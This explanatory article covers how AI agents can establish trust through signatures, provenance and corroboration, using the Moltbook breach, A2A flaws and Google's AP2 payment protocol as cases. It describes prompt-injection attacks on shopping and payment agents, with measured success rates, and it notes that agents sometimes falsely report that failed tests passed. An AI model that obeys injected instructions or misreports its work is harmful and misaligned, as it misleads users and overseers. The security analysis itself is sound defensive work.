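# Signatures, provenance records and cross-checking as grounds for trust between AI agents

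## What a receiving agent needs to know about a message

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to read messages, call tools such as a database or a payment service, and take actions. Agents increasingly work in teams and act on one another's messages. For example, a planning agent hands a task to a coding agent, or a customer-service agent asks a payments agent to refund a customer. Two protocols, Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), have standardised how such messages travel. Neither gives the receiver a way to check a claim about what the sender did without relying on the sender. Engineers have proposed adding such checks through cryptographic signatures, records of where a claim came from, and comparison against several sources.

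Take a shop in which agent A answers customers and agent B controls payments. A asks B to refund $120 on order 81, and adds that a manager approved the refund and that the tests passed, meaning the automated tests of the shop's refund software. The example simplifies one that Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, uses to introduce a protocol for messages that carry log records as proof. Before paying, B needs answers to five questions:

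1. Who sent this message?
2. Is it unaltered and fresh, or has someone changed the amount or sent an old request again?
3. Did the sender have permission to ask for this refund?
4. Did the stated events happen? Did a manager approve, and did the tests run and pass?
5. Is the claim true now? The code may have changed since the tests passed, and the manager may have withdrawn the approval.

B may have good answers to some of these questions and none to the rest. A may be the agent it appears to be, and be allowed to request refunds, but still be wrong about the tests. Security guidance tends to concentrate on who sent a message, whether it was altered and what the sender is permitted to do. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, for instance, repeats a consultancy's list of six principles for agent communication: authentication (establishing who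 is communicating), authorization (determining what an agent may do), encryption, audit logs, data integrity and "zero trust". Of these, only audit logs are relevant to whether the events described in a message happened.

The manager's approval falls under two of the questions. It is an event that may or may not have happened, and it is also the basis for A's permission, so its terms matter as much as its existence. In Ghosh's version, a manager called Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on order 81, for one hour, with no right to pass the permission on. A request to refund $120 on order 81 within that hour fits those terms. A request for order 82 does not, and neither does one that arrives ninety minutes after the approval, although in both cases it would be true that a manager had approved a refund.

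### How a signature works

A digital signature is a value that the sender computes from a message with a private key and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The signature depends on the message's exact bytes, so the sender has to fix those before signing. Agents usually exchange data as JSON, a text format that allows the same data to be written in different ways. For example, {"amount": 12000, "order": 81} and {"order": 81, "amount": 12000} mean the same thing but consist of different bytes, so a signature on one would fail on the other. A canonical form avoids this by allowing only one way to write the same data. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785) puts the fields in a set order, writes every number in one prescribed way and escapes as few characters as possible.

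Loose parsing can also let a checking program approve one amount while a paying program sends another, under a single valid signature. This can happen when a message contains two fields named "amount", because one program may keep the first and the other the last. Ghosh found a family of such differences between parsers while building the protocol. For example, one JSON parser reads the number 1e400 as infinity and another returns an error. The protocol therefore rejects duplicate fields and out-of-range numbers before it checks anything else.

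The sender next runs the message through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns bytes of any length into a short digest. Changing a single byte gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same digest. The sender combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. The receiver recomputes the digest from the message and uses the public key to check it against the signature.

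Ed25519, the scheme in Ghosh's protocol, folds the hashing into the signing, and its arithmetic is short enough to follow. The private key yields a secret number x. The public key is P = xG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and xG means G added to itself x times. To sign a message m, the signer

- derives a fresh secret number r and computes R = rG;
- hashes R, P and m together to get a number h;
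- computes s = r + hx, modulo the order of G, and sends the pair (R, s) as the signature.

The receiver recomputes h and tests whether sG = R + hP. For a genuine signature the two sides are equal, because sG = (r + hx)G = rG + h(xG). If anyone alters m, h changes and the equation fails. Anyone who could recover x from P could sign any message, so the scheme's security depends on the difficulty of doing that, which is known as the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. ECDSA, the other common scheme, uses a different equation but depends on the same kind of problem.

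Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind web encryption, protects a message only while it is moving. *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), points out that someone can change a message while it sits in a queue without the receiver noticing. A signature on the message itself keeps working through any number of stops. The guide considers TLS with ordinary authentication sufficient in most cases when two agents talk directly within one security zone.

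### Whose key, and which copy of the message

The equation ties a signature to a public key but doesn't show whose key it is, so B has to learn that from somewhere else. The simplest method is pinning, in which B's operator writes A's public key into B's configuration by hand. This works for a few agents but is laborious for thousands, since every new key requires another edit. Certificates scale better because B needs to pin only the key of a certificate authority, which signs statements that a given key belongs to a given name. A2A has a related device, the Agent Card, which is a file describing an agent. The card's owner can sign it, but B must then find out which key belongs to the owner. Every such chain ends in a trust root, a party whose honesty the check assumes but cannot test.

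AWS recommends separate keys for each trust zone (a group of agents under the same security rules), so that a stolen key exposes only that zone. But if all the agents in a zone sign with the same key, the receiving agent can use a valid signature to identify the zone a request came from, but not which agent sent it.

A signature alone does not prevent replay, in which an attacker copies A's signed request and sends it to B again. The signature still verifies, so B pays a second $120. To prevent this, A includes the time, the intended recipient, and a nonce (a random value used only once) in the signed bytes. B accepts a message only if its timestamp is within, say, five minutes of B's own clock, and keeps a list of the nonces that arrived in that window so that it can recognise a repeated one as a replay. The time limit lets B discard old nonces, and the recipient's name stops an attacker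 from sending the request to a second payments agent that has never seen the nonce.

This defence fails if B loses its list in a restart, if several copies of B keep separate lists, or if the clocks drift too far apart. Ghosh therefore states that the protocol assumes agreeing clocks and a shared replay record. A nonce also cannot detect that A has asked for the same refund twice. If A signs two separate requests, both are fresh, so B has to check whether order 81 has already been refunded.

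### What a valid signature implies

If B has the right public key and the scheme is sound, a valid signature implies that someone able to use A's private key signed exactly these bytes. From the nonce and the timestamp, B also knows that the message is recent and that B has not acted on it before. The signer may be A, a thief with a copy of the key, or another program on A's machine with access to it. The signature proves nothing about the manager or the tests. In Ghosh's words, "A lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie." Identity does not establish permission either. The specification of ANP, another agent protocol, combines signed requests with a time window and a list of used nonces, and it warns explicitly that authentication alone does not imply business authority.

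Relying on a signature assumes that nobody can forge it, and in December 2026 that assumption is in some doubt for Ed25519 and for ECDSA on the common curve P-256. On December 2, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but said these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Neither government named the algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the National Security Agency's (NSA) list of algorithms to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is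 less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified the larger curve P-384 and RSA, an older scheme, so the list might look the same without any new attack. Valsorda's reading has since gained some support for P-256, because Chrome plans to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on March 15, 2027, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). That plan is not evidence either way about Ed25519. The main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, which is based on mathematical objects called lattices, looks sounder. Anthropic published a quantum attack on such lattice problems on November 30, but it would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, and the US standards agency, NIST (2026), remains confident in its post-quantum standards.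 Another standard, SLH-DSA, uses hash functions instead of lattices, so the attack does not apply to it, as Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* explains. Where agents cannot yet move to ML-DSA, Valsorda's stopgap is P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

### Why language models make this harder

An ordinary payments program reads an amount from one field and an order number from another, and does not follow instructions written in a customer's comment. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the customer's email and the output of its tools as one stretch of text, and all of it can affect what the model does next. Developers label the parts and train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but training makes this more likely and does not guarantee it.

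Prompt injection is text in an agent's input, placed by someone without authority, that changes what the agent does. A customer might end a complaint by saying that a manager has already approved a $120 refund, that the tests have passed, and that the assistant should forward this to payments. If agent A accepts this without checking, it writes a refund request, signs it and sends it to agent B. A's operator is honest and nobody has stolen A's key or altered the message, so B's signature check succeeds, even though the customer in effect wrote the request.

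A report can be false without an attacker being involved. Language models sometimes report tool results that did not occur, so Ghosh treats an agent's account of its own work as weak evidence, whether or not anyone has compromised the agent. Agent A might start the tests, get an error back, and write that they passed. A conventional program would normally do this only if a programmer had made a mistake in the reporting code, and fixing that code would end the problem.

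B is usually a language-model agent too, so A's message is untrusted text that can steer B. The signature check should therefore run in ordinary code before the model sees the message. AWS likewise tells receivers to reject a message without processing it if verification fails. This check blocks forgeries but not injected instructions inside a message that A really signed. Errors then spread to other agents. If B tells an accounting agent that a manager approved the refund, the accounting agent receives B's valid signature on a claim that B never checked, and does not see the customer's email.

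### Provenance and corroboration

Provenance is a record of where a piece of data or a claim came from and what happened to it on the way. For the test claim, a useful record would include the version of the code, the tests that ran, the time and the result. Provenance records are mainly meant to show whether the stated events happened. A record of the manager's approval, with its limits on amount, order and time, would also help B decide whether A had permission.

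The value of such a record depends above all on who wrote it. If A wrote it, B only has a more detailed version of A's own claim. The system that ran the tests could instead sign an attestation, a statement by a party that it observed an event or state, so that B relies on that system rather than on A. SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, applies the same principle to software builds: the build platform should generate the provenance, since an attacker may have compromised the individual build steps. Relying on the test system helps if it is harder to manipulate than a model that reads customers' email, but it helps much less if A can edit the test system's configuration to make any code pass.

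Provenance also describes the past. A record that the tests passed on Monday is still genuine after a programmer breaks the refund code on Tuesday. B can reduce the risk of relying on an outdated record by comparing the code version in it with the version now running. This is a better test than the record's age, because code can change within a minute or stay the same for a year. An approval is harder to check this way, so unless it has an expiry time, B has to ask whether it still stands.

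By asking, B can get corroboration, which is support for a claim from more than one source. B could contact the manager directly or query the test system just before paying. Either step helps settle whether the events happened and, because B chooses when to check, whether the claim is true now. Extra sources help only to the extent that they can be right when A is wrong. Two more agents that have read the same customer email will confirm the approval without adding evidence. One party can also pose as many (a Sybil attack), and separate models may be wrong on the same questions (error correlation). For this refund, one reply from the manager is stronger evidence than the agreement of ten agents that heard about the approval from A.

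## Moltbook and signed agent identities

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. It drew wide attention in late January 2026. Its founder said publicly that an AI had written all of its code. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, the company's researchers found on January 31 that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's entire database.

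Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a hosted database service. Websites that use Supabase normally contain a key that any visitor can see, which is safe as long as the developers set rules for which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave any visitor access to every table. The tables held about 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some conversations, agents had sent each other credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys.

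Moltbook closed the tables containing tokens and email addresses within an hour and a half of Wiz's report. An hour later Wiz found that it could still edit any post, and proved it by replacing the title and text of a live post. Moltbook then blocked editing and had closed the last open tables by 01:00 UTC on February 1. Wiz doesn't report that anyone misused the access, but it considers all posts, votes and reputation scores from that period open to doubt. An attacker could have added a prompt injection to a popular post, and thousands of agents would have read it under the original author's name.

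### Bearer tokens

A bearer token is a long random string that a program sends with each request to identify itself. The server accepts any request that contains the right string, no matter who sent it. Anyone who copied the token of KingMolt, a Moltbook agent with a reputation score above 500,000, could therefore have posted and sent messages as KingMolt.

A token has to travel to the server with every request, so it can leak from the agent, a log file or the server's database. With signatures, the private key never leaves its holder, and the server needs only the public key. If Moltbook had stored 1.5 million public keys instead of tokens, a thief who read them could not have used them to sign anything. A stolen token also works for any request, whereas someone who copies a signed post can only resend that post.

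Even without signatures, Moltbook could have limited the damage by storing only a hash of each token. The server can check an incoming token by hashing it and comparing the result, but a thief can't recover a long random token from its hash. Hashing doesn't help if the token leaks from somewhere else, such as a private message. A sender-constrained token is protected even then, because the server accepts it only with a fresh signature from a particular private key. On September 15, the US standards agency finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

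### One owner, many agents

Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but Wiz found about 17,000 human owners in the database, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Registration had no rate limit, so a short program could have created millions of accounts. The site also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person posting through a script.

This left Moltbook open to a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Suppose an agent is choosing a software package and sees that 5,000 Moltbook accounts recommend the same one. This is good evidence if the accounts belong to 5,000 people who each tried the package, but no better than a single recommendation if one person created them all, and the agent can't tell which is the case. The ratio of 88 to 1 doesn't prove that anyone carried out a Sybil attack, since an owner may have harmless reasons to run many agents. Wiz attributes the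 ratio to how new such networks are.

### What signed posts would have changed

If each agent had signed its posts with a private key kept on its owner's computer, reading the database would not have let an attacker impersonate anyone, and editing a post would have invalidated its signature. But this protection depends on several design details.

- Readers need to get the public keys from somewhere other than Moltbook's database. An attacker who could change every table could have replaced an agent's public key as well as its post, and signed the new text with a key of their own.
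- Readers have to check the signatures themselves. If only Moltbook's server checked them, when the posts first arrived, nobody would notice a later edit in the database.
- Signatures on posts don't reveal deleted posts or false vote counts. To protect the counts, agents would have to sign each vote, and readers would have to add the votes up.
- The private key needs to be out of the language model's reach. Agents that put OpenAI keys into private messages could do the same with their own signing keys. A separate program can hold the key and sign on request, although a prompt injection could still lead the agent to request a signature on a harmful post.

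Signing makes it hard to impersonate an existing agent, but it would not have stopped the Sybil attack because it does not make new agents harder to create. An ordinary laptop can generate a million Ed25519 key pairs in minutes, and each pair would produce valid signatures.

### Signing web requests

Agents mostly reach websites through HTTP, the protocol browsers use. The standard RFC 9421 defines how to sign parts of an HTTP request. Meunier and Major (2026) adapt this standard for agents and other bots in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF sets many of the internet's technical standards.

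Under the draft, an agent adds to a request a signature, a list of the parts the signature covers, and a web address where the agent's operator publishes its public keys. The server fetches the keys from that address and checks the signature. It then treats the address, rather than the key, as the agent's identity, so the operator can replace a key without losing the agent's reputation. This would have met the first condition above, because an attacker with full control of Moltbook's database still could not change the keys on an operator's own website.

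The signature must cover the name of the server, the address of the keys and an expiry time, which Meunier and Major recommend setting at most 24 hours ahead. It need not cover the page requested or the content sent. Anyone who copies such a signature can therefore attach it to any other request to the same server until it expires, as with a short-lived bearer token. An agent can prevent this by also signing the page's path and a digest of the content. The draft leaves the digest optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, and computing one would slow every agent that sends large files.

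Moltbook would have needed the digest, because without it a signature would show whose agent was posting but would not protect the text of the post. Moltbook would also have had to store the signature and pass it on to readers, because RFC 9421 protects a request on its way to the server but not the post once it is stored in the server's database.

The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key quickly. The operator can remove the key from its website, but each server keeps accepting the key until it next refreshes its copy. The draft also doesn't address Sybil attacks. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon its address and set up another, and they aim the protocol at honest agents that want websites to recognise them. One website can also host any number of key addresses, so a server can't infer the number of operators from the number of addresses.

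### Signed Agent Cards

An A2A Agent Card lists an agent's skills, the address for requests and the accepted ways of logging in. Other agents read the card before they have any other reason to trust its owner. An attacker can exploit this by copying a trusted agent's card and changing only the address, so that other agents send their tasks to the attacker. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes this attack, known as shadowing, and explains how signed cards counter it: if the owner has signed the card, any change to the address makes the signature check fail. Signing and checking are both optional, according to *Card Signing*, the documentation from the agent-building framework AG2, so a signature protects only the clients that check it.

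The signature covers the card but not the messages the agent sends afterwards. For those, A2A relies on whichever login method the card names, such as an API key, an OAuth token (a temporary pass issued by a login service) or mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. Ghumare's first example of sending an agent a message uses a bearer token. So a company could sign all of its cards correctly and still have Moltbook's problem if someone copied its tokens.

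A valid signature on a card also doesn't show whose key made it. The signature can include a web address for fetching the public key, but an attacker who forges a whole card can point to their own key, and the check will succeed. Ghumare therefore advises clients to check the signature first, then decide separately whether they trust the organisation behind the key.

### Tying a card to a running program

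Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares Agent Cards to a business card that says "doctor", which anyone can print. A malicious program inside a company's network could publish a card in which it claims to be the payment processor, and nothing in the card itself connects that claim to the program serving it.

Red Hat's answer is workload identity, a credential that the computing platform issues to a running program. The platform bases it on what it can observe, such as the account under which the program runs, rather than on the program's description of itself. Red Hat's system uses SPIFFE, a standard for such credentials, and SPIRE, the software that issues them. It runs on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, and works as follows:

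1. When an agent starts, SPIRE gives it a certificate that names its account and the part of the system it runs in.
2. A helper program signs the agent's card with the certificate's private key and attaches the certificate to the signature.
3. Kagenti, Red Hat's open-source tool for managing agents, checks that SPIRE issued the certificate and that this account is allowed to serve this card.
4. If the check fails, Kagenti either records a warning or marks the card as untrusted and cuts the program off from most of the network, depending on how the company has set it up.

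The false payment processor would fail at step 3 because it runs under the wrong account. But the platform can't confirm that an agent has the skills listed on its card, or that it will use them honestly. Red Hat points out that an attacker who controls the company's build process could put an altered card into a genuine program, and the check would still pass. Red Hat is exploring a second signature, made when the software is built, to detect this. Detailed rules about which agents may call which others are planned but not yet in place.

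The trust root here is SPIRE and whoever administers it, which is reasonable within one company. But Moltbook's agents belonged to thousands of strangers, any of whom could run their own copy of SPIRE and certify whatever they liked. The certificates would help Moltbook only if it already had grounds to trust the strangers who issued them.

### Flaws in the A2A specification

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, looked for attacks that remain possible when every party follows A2A's rules and turns on every optional safeguard, including card signing. They used language models to break version 1.0 of the specification into 929 statements, from which they built a map of the protocol with 37 states and 76 possible steps between them. They then searched the map for harmful sequences of steps that no rule forbids. Fifteen distinct candidates passed an automated check, and 11 of them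 survived the researchers' own review.

They describe three of the flaws in detail. One is that the signature on a card confirms only who published it, and nothing verifies the skills it lists. A rogue agent can sign its own card, claim expertise in, say, tax records, receive confidential files and return invented results without breaking a rule.

Another problem arises when agents pass a task along a chain, because each agent can identify only the one that called it directly. Suppose a user gives a task to agent A, which passes it to a malicious agent B, which passes it to agent C. If C needs a password for an outside service, its request goes back through B and A, and appears to the user to come from A. The user can't tell which agent requested the password or why, and B can copy any credential that passes through it.

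The remaining flaw is that A2A doesn't record who owns a conversation. It gives each conversation an identifier so that an agent can remember earlier tasks. This identifier has the same weakness as a bearer token, because any logged-in client that learns it can add messages to someone else's conversation and receive answers based on its contents.

Lotfi and colleagues propose signed statements from third parties about an agent's skills, a signed record of who started a task and which agents passed it on, and an ownership check for conversations. They built a formal model of the flaw each fix addresses, and adding the fix stopped the attack in all three models. They reported the delegation and conversation flaws to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes.

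The researchers analysed the specification and did not attack running systems. Developers can add ownership checks that the specification doesn't require, so some A2A products may already be safe from some of these attacks. There may also be more than 11 flaws. The researchers calculated their overall accuracy score of 84.6% on the assumption that the method missed none, but the reviewers examined only the candidates that the method had found.

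### Limiting how many agents one person can have

None of these mechanisms limits how many agents one person can create. To limit them, a site has to tie each identity to something an attacker can't easily get more of. One candidate is a proof-of-person credential. An issuer checks that each applicant is a real person who has not applied before, for instance by examining a passport or scanning an iris, and issues only one credential to each person. A site then allows a fixed number of agents per credential. With a limit of ten, Moltbook's 17,000 owners could have run at most 170,000 agents, and anyone who wanted 1.5 million would have needed the credentials of 150,000 people. Some people would sell or lend theirs, so a limit would make fake crowds harder to create but wouldn't prevent them.

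The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to a particular person exposes personal information and makes the person easy to track, and they suggest keys that represent a role or a company instead. This is sensible for privacy, but it removes the link to a person that a limit on agents per person would depend on. Zero-knowledge proofs can ease this conflict. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a person can prove that they hold a valid credential without showing which one. The proof can also produce a pseudonym that stays the same on one site but differs between sites. Moltbook could then count a person's agents without learning their name, and two sites could not combine their records. However, the credential's issuer would still have handled the person's passport or iris scan.

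The other drawback is central control. An issuer can refuse to give someone a credential, or withdraw it later, which would shut down all of that person's agents. People without a passport may have no way to apply. A dishonest or hacked issuer could invent a million people, and every site that trusted the issuer would accept them. Using several issuers spreads this power, but then someone has to make sure nobody collects credentials from more than one.

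Sites could instead require a legal identity, such as a registered company that answers for its agents. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an "agent passport", in which an issuing authority signs a statement linking an agent to its public key and to one of five levels of trust, from unsigned to fully audited. Sharif argues that a key an agent generated for itself gives others no reason to believe the agent's claims. In Sharif's own survey of more than 1,900 MCP servers in April 2026, 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, signed messages or replay protection. Unlike a pseudonym, a passport that leads back to a company gives the victim of a bad payment someone to sue. Someone could still set up many shell companies, but each costs money and leaves a public record. For a forum such as Moltbook, a limit per person seems the better fit, because the site needs to know how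 many people are speaking rather than who they are.

### The state of standards

In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a possible NIST project on agent identity and asked for comments. Its questions included how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys, how an agent can prove that a person gave it authority, and how to keep logs that nobody can secretly change. The project would build on existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE. Its first phase would cover only agents within companies and leave out those from untrusted outside sources, the kind Moltbook had to deal with.

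The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Two industry coalitions, for example, asked for lasting logs that distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did (Kotz, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). In a post based on the comments, NIST concluded that many of the problems are ones identity systems have had for decades.

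*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on October 27, sets out ten principles that NIST developed from this feedback, covering both consumer and company uses. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. If sites could trace every agent to its launcher, they could also count agents per owner, but on a public network someone would still have to vouch for the owners. NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a practical guide, and is still taking comments on the project.

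*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, likewise recommends applying existing standards to agents rather than inventing new protocols. SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* reports that the March version called fixed API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" and required credentials bound to a cryptographic key instead. Moltbook's 1.5 million tokens were fixed API keys. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. Like Meunier and Major's draft on signed web requests, it is still a working document, not yet a standard.

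## Signed payment mandates in Google's AP2

A shop can learn from a signed identity which agent is calling, but not whether the agent's user agreed to buy anything. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, adds evidence of that agreement in the form of mandates, which are signed records of what the user asked for, what the merchant offered and what the user agreed to pay. Agents can exchange mandates over A2A. In April 2026 Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, and released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is away.

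### One purchase under version 0.1

AP2's sample messages follow a request for red shoes through three mandates:

- The intent mandate holds the request in the user's words, a condition that the shoes be refundable, and an expiry time. The shopping agent writes it and the user signs it, so the agent can later prove what it had permission to look for.
- The cart mandate lists one item, "Cool Shoes Max", at $120, and carries the merchant's signature, which fixes the price and stops the merchant from later denying the offer.
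- The payment mandate repeats the order number and the $120 total, includes a token for the card, and carries the user's authorization. It goes to the card network and the bank that issued the card, so that they know an agent took part.

AP2's documents leave some doubt about who has to sign the cart. According to *Core Concepts*, the merchant writes the cart and the user signs it, but the sample cart has only the merchant's signature and a field indicating that no user signature is required. The sample cart also doesn't include the shoes' colour or size, so a bank could check every signature in the chain and still not know what colour they are.

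### Open and closed mandates in version 0.2

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces the three mandates with two types. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider (usually a digital wallet), the card network and the merchant's payment processor. Each type has an open form, which sets limits on a future purchase, and a closed form, which authorizes a particular purchase. In effect, a pair of open mandates replaces the old intent mandate, and a closed checkout mandate replaces the old cart mandate.

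| Mandate | Who signs | What the signature fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | The user | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants, and the agent's public key |
| Open payment | The user | Limits such as a maximum amount, allowed payees and allowed cards, and the agent's public key |
| Closed checkout | The user if present, otherwise the agent | One checkout that the merchant has signed |
| Closed payment | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The amount, payee and card for that same checkout |

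In a worked example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user wants a particular limited-edition shoe. The open mandates name that shoe and one merchant, set a maximum of $200 and expire after an hour. The user signs them and leaves, and the purchase continues as follows:

1. The merchant signs a checkout for one pair at $199.
2. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, puts the hash of the merchant's signed checkout in both, and signs them with its own key.
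3. The wallet checks the payment mandate against the user's limits and issues a payment token for this purchase only.
4. The merchant checks that the hash matches its own checkout and that the user allowed this item and this shop. It then passes the token to its payment processor.
5. The processor and the merchant each sign a receipt containing the hash of the closed mandate it answers.

The shared hash ties the payment to one cart, so someone who steals the payment mandate can't use it to buy something else. It also protects privacy, because the wallet can approve the payment without receiving details of the purchase.

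If the user is present, open mandates are unnecessary. The agent sends the final checkout to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model, and the user approves the closed mandates there.

In both cases, the "user's" signature may come from a key that the user does not hold. AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign once the user has consented, and the key named in the worked example is a provider's key. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 0.2, points out that the provider is then the trust root.

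### Evidence in a dispute

Suppose the user's bank statement shows $249 instead of $199. An investigator would recompute the hash of the merchant's signed checkout, confirm that both closed mandates contain it, check the signatures and limits, and match each receipt to its mandate. If all these checks pass and the payment mandate lists $199, the user authorized only $199, and the error came later. An investigator can also use these records to refute a user who denies approving a purchase or a merchant who denies offering a price.

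According to AP2, records that pass these checks can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". This overstates what they show about the shopping agent, because they leave out the product pages it read and the alternatives it rejected. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), which studies the evidence that merchants' websites provide, notes that when an agent chooses, the only record of the terms on display is the agent's own.

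AP2 doesn't specify how long to keep the records or how to use them to settle a dispute. The signatures have to stay hard to forge for as long as the records are kept. This is a concern because AP2's examples use ECDSA on the curve P-256, one of the schemes in doubt since December 2026.

### How merchants' text changes the agent's choice

AP2's signatures protect a purchase only after the agent has chosen a product, and the agent bases that choice partly on text that merchants write. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested the effect of such text in January on an AP2 shopping agent they built with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Instructions hidden in a product's description put that product first in all ten trials, and it never came first unexpectedly in ten trials without them. In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data and succeeded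 twice. These results show that such attacks can work, but ten trials of a single shopping task are too few to estimate how often they would.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger test on the unmodified sample code for version 0.2 and published it in September. In their scenario the user, the shopping agent and the wallet are all honest, and the attacker is a merchant who writes misleading product text. They tried three families of attack:

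- **Vault Whisper:** The text instructs the agent to look up another customer's payment methods. This succeeded in 90% of 50 trials.
- **Branded Whisper:** The text instructs the agent to change the cart, for example by adding an item, raising a price or paying a different merchant. This succeeded in 56% of 50 trials.
- **Selection Whisper:** The text contains no instruction. It makes a false claim about a product, such as whether it is in stock, and the agent then recommends a more expensive one. This succeeded in 73.3% of 90 trials.

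None of these attacks breaks a signature. The merchant signs the manipulated cart, the mandates match it, and every check succeeds.

The three rates are not directly comparable, because those for Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model in AP2's sample agents, while the rate for Selection Whisper is for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Selection Whisper succeeded in only 23.3% of trials on the older model, so the upgrade made this problem worse. The Vault and Branded rates are also closer to an attacker's best result than to a typical one, because Louck and colleagues reworded the instructions over three rounds to make them more effective. In the first round, the rates were 32% for Vault Whisper and 14% for Branded Whisper.

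Selection Whisper worked on all seventeen Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first seemed to resist completely because a length limit had cut off its replies before they named a product. With complete replies, the rate was 61.9%. Louck and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which accepted the false claim in 41.1% of trials, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which accepted it in 1.2%. The Claude model declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third product.

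A model can therefore resist the false claim, but AP2's maintainers can't rely on this because they don't control which models other companies use in their agents. Changing the protocol wouldn't remove the problem either. In two unrelated agent systems, the claim changed the agent's choice in 59 of 60 trials, compared with none of 60 without it.

### Why a false fact is harder to refuse than a command

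Product descriptions have no legitimate reason to contain instructions for an agent, so a model can learn to ignore any it finds there without losing anything. It can't ignore the facts in them, because it needs those to shop. Some sold-out notices are true, and an agent that ignored them all would keep trying to buy things it can't get. A false notice can look exactly like a true one, so the agent has to check the claim elsewhere. Asking the merchant, as Claude Opus 5 sometimes did, is a weak check if that merchant made the false claim.

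Some of Louck and colleagues' results support this explanation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios, but acted on a false claim with the same aim in 9 of 32. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough. Across 27 models from six organizations, the false claim succeeded in 71.8% of trials.

Louck and colleagues also tried false claims on Google's consumer assistant. It rejected the most effective one in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but accepted it in all twelve when it read the same sentence on a web page. Its defences seem to cover what users type but not the pages it fetches, and merchants' text normally reaches it through those pages.

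### Limits in the mandates

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* describes preventing prompt injection as "infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on the constraints in the mandates to limit the damage. The merchant and the wallet check these constraints with ordinary code. In the $199 example, an agent that acted on every false claim on the merchant's page could still buy only that shoe, from that merchant, for at most $200.

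This approach has some experimental support. Louck and colleagues checked the outcomes of successful attacks against the kinds of limits that AP2's sample agent for absent users sets. A list of allowed payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a price ceiling stopped all 534 inflated prices. The ceiling did not stop any of the 597 extra items, because these left the total unchanged. It stopped all 567 purchases of a more expensive promoted product, but only when the ceiling was tight.

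AP2 also defines a limit on which items can be bought, which should block an unlisted extra, but the user has to list the acceptable products in advance. A more precise list makes the purchase safer but leaves the agent less to decide.

The limits also work only if someone sets them. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present sets none, and AP2's code treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. This is partly by design, since AP2 places limits in open mandates and asks a user who is present to approve the final cart instead. But that approval is a weak defence against Selection Whisper, because the user sees the expensive product and its price but not necessarily the cheaper one the agent rejected or the false reason for rejecting it.

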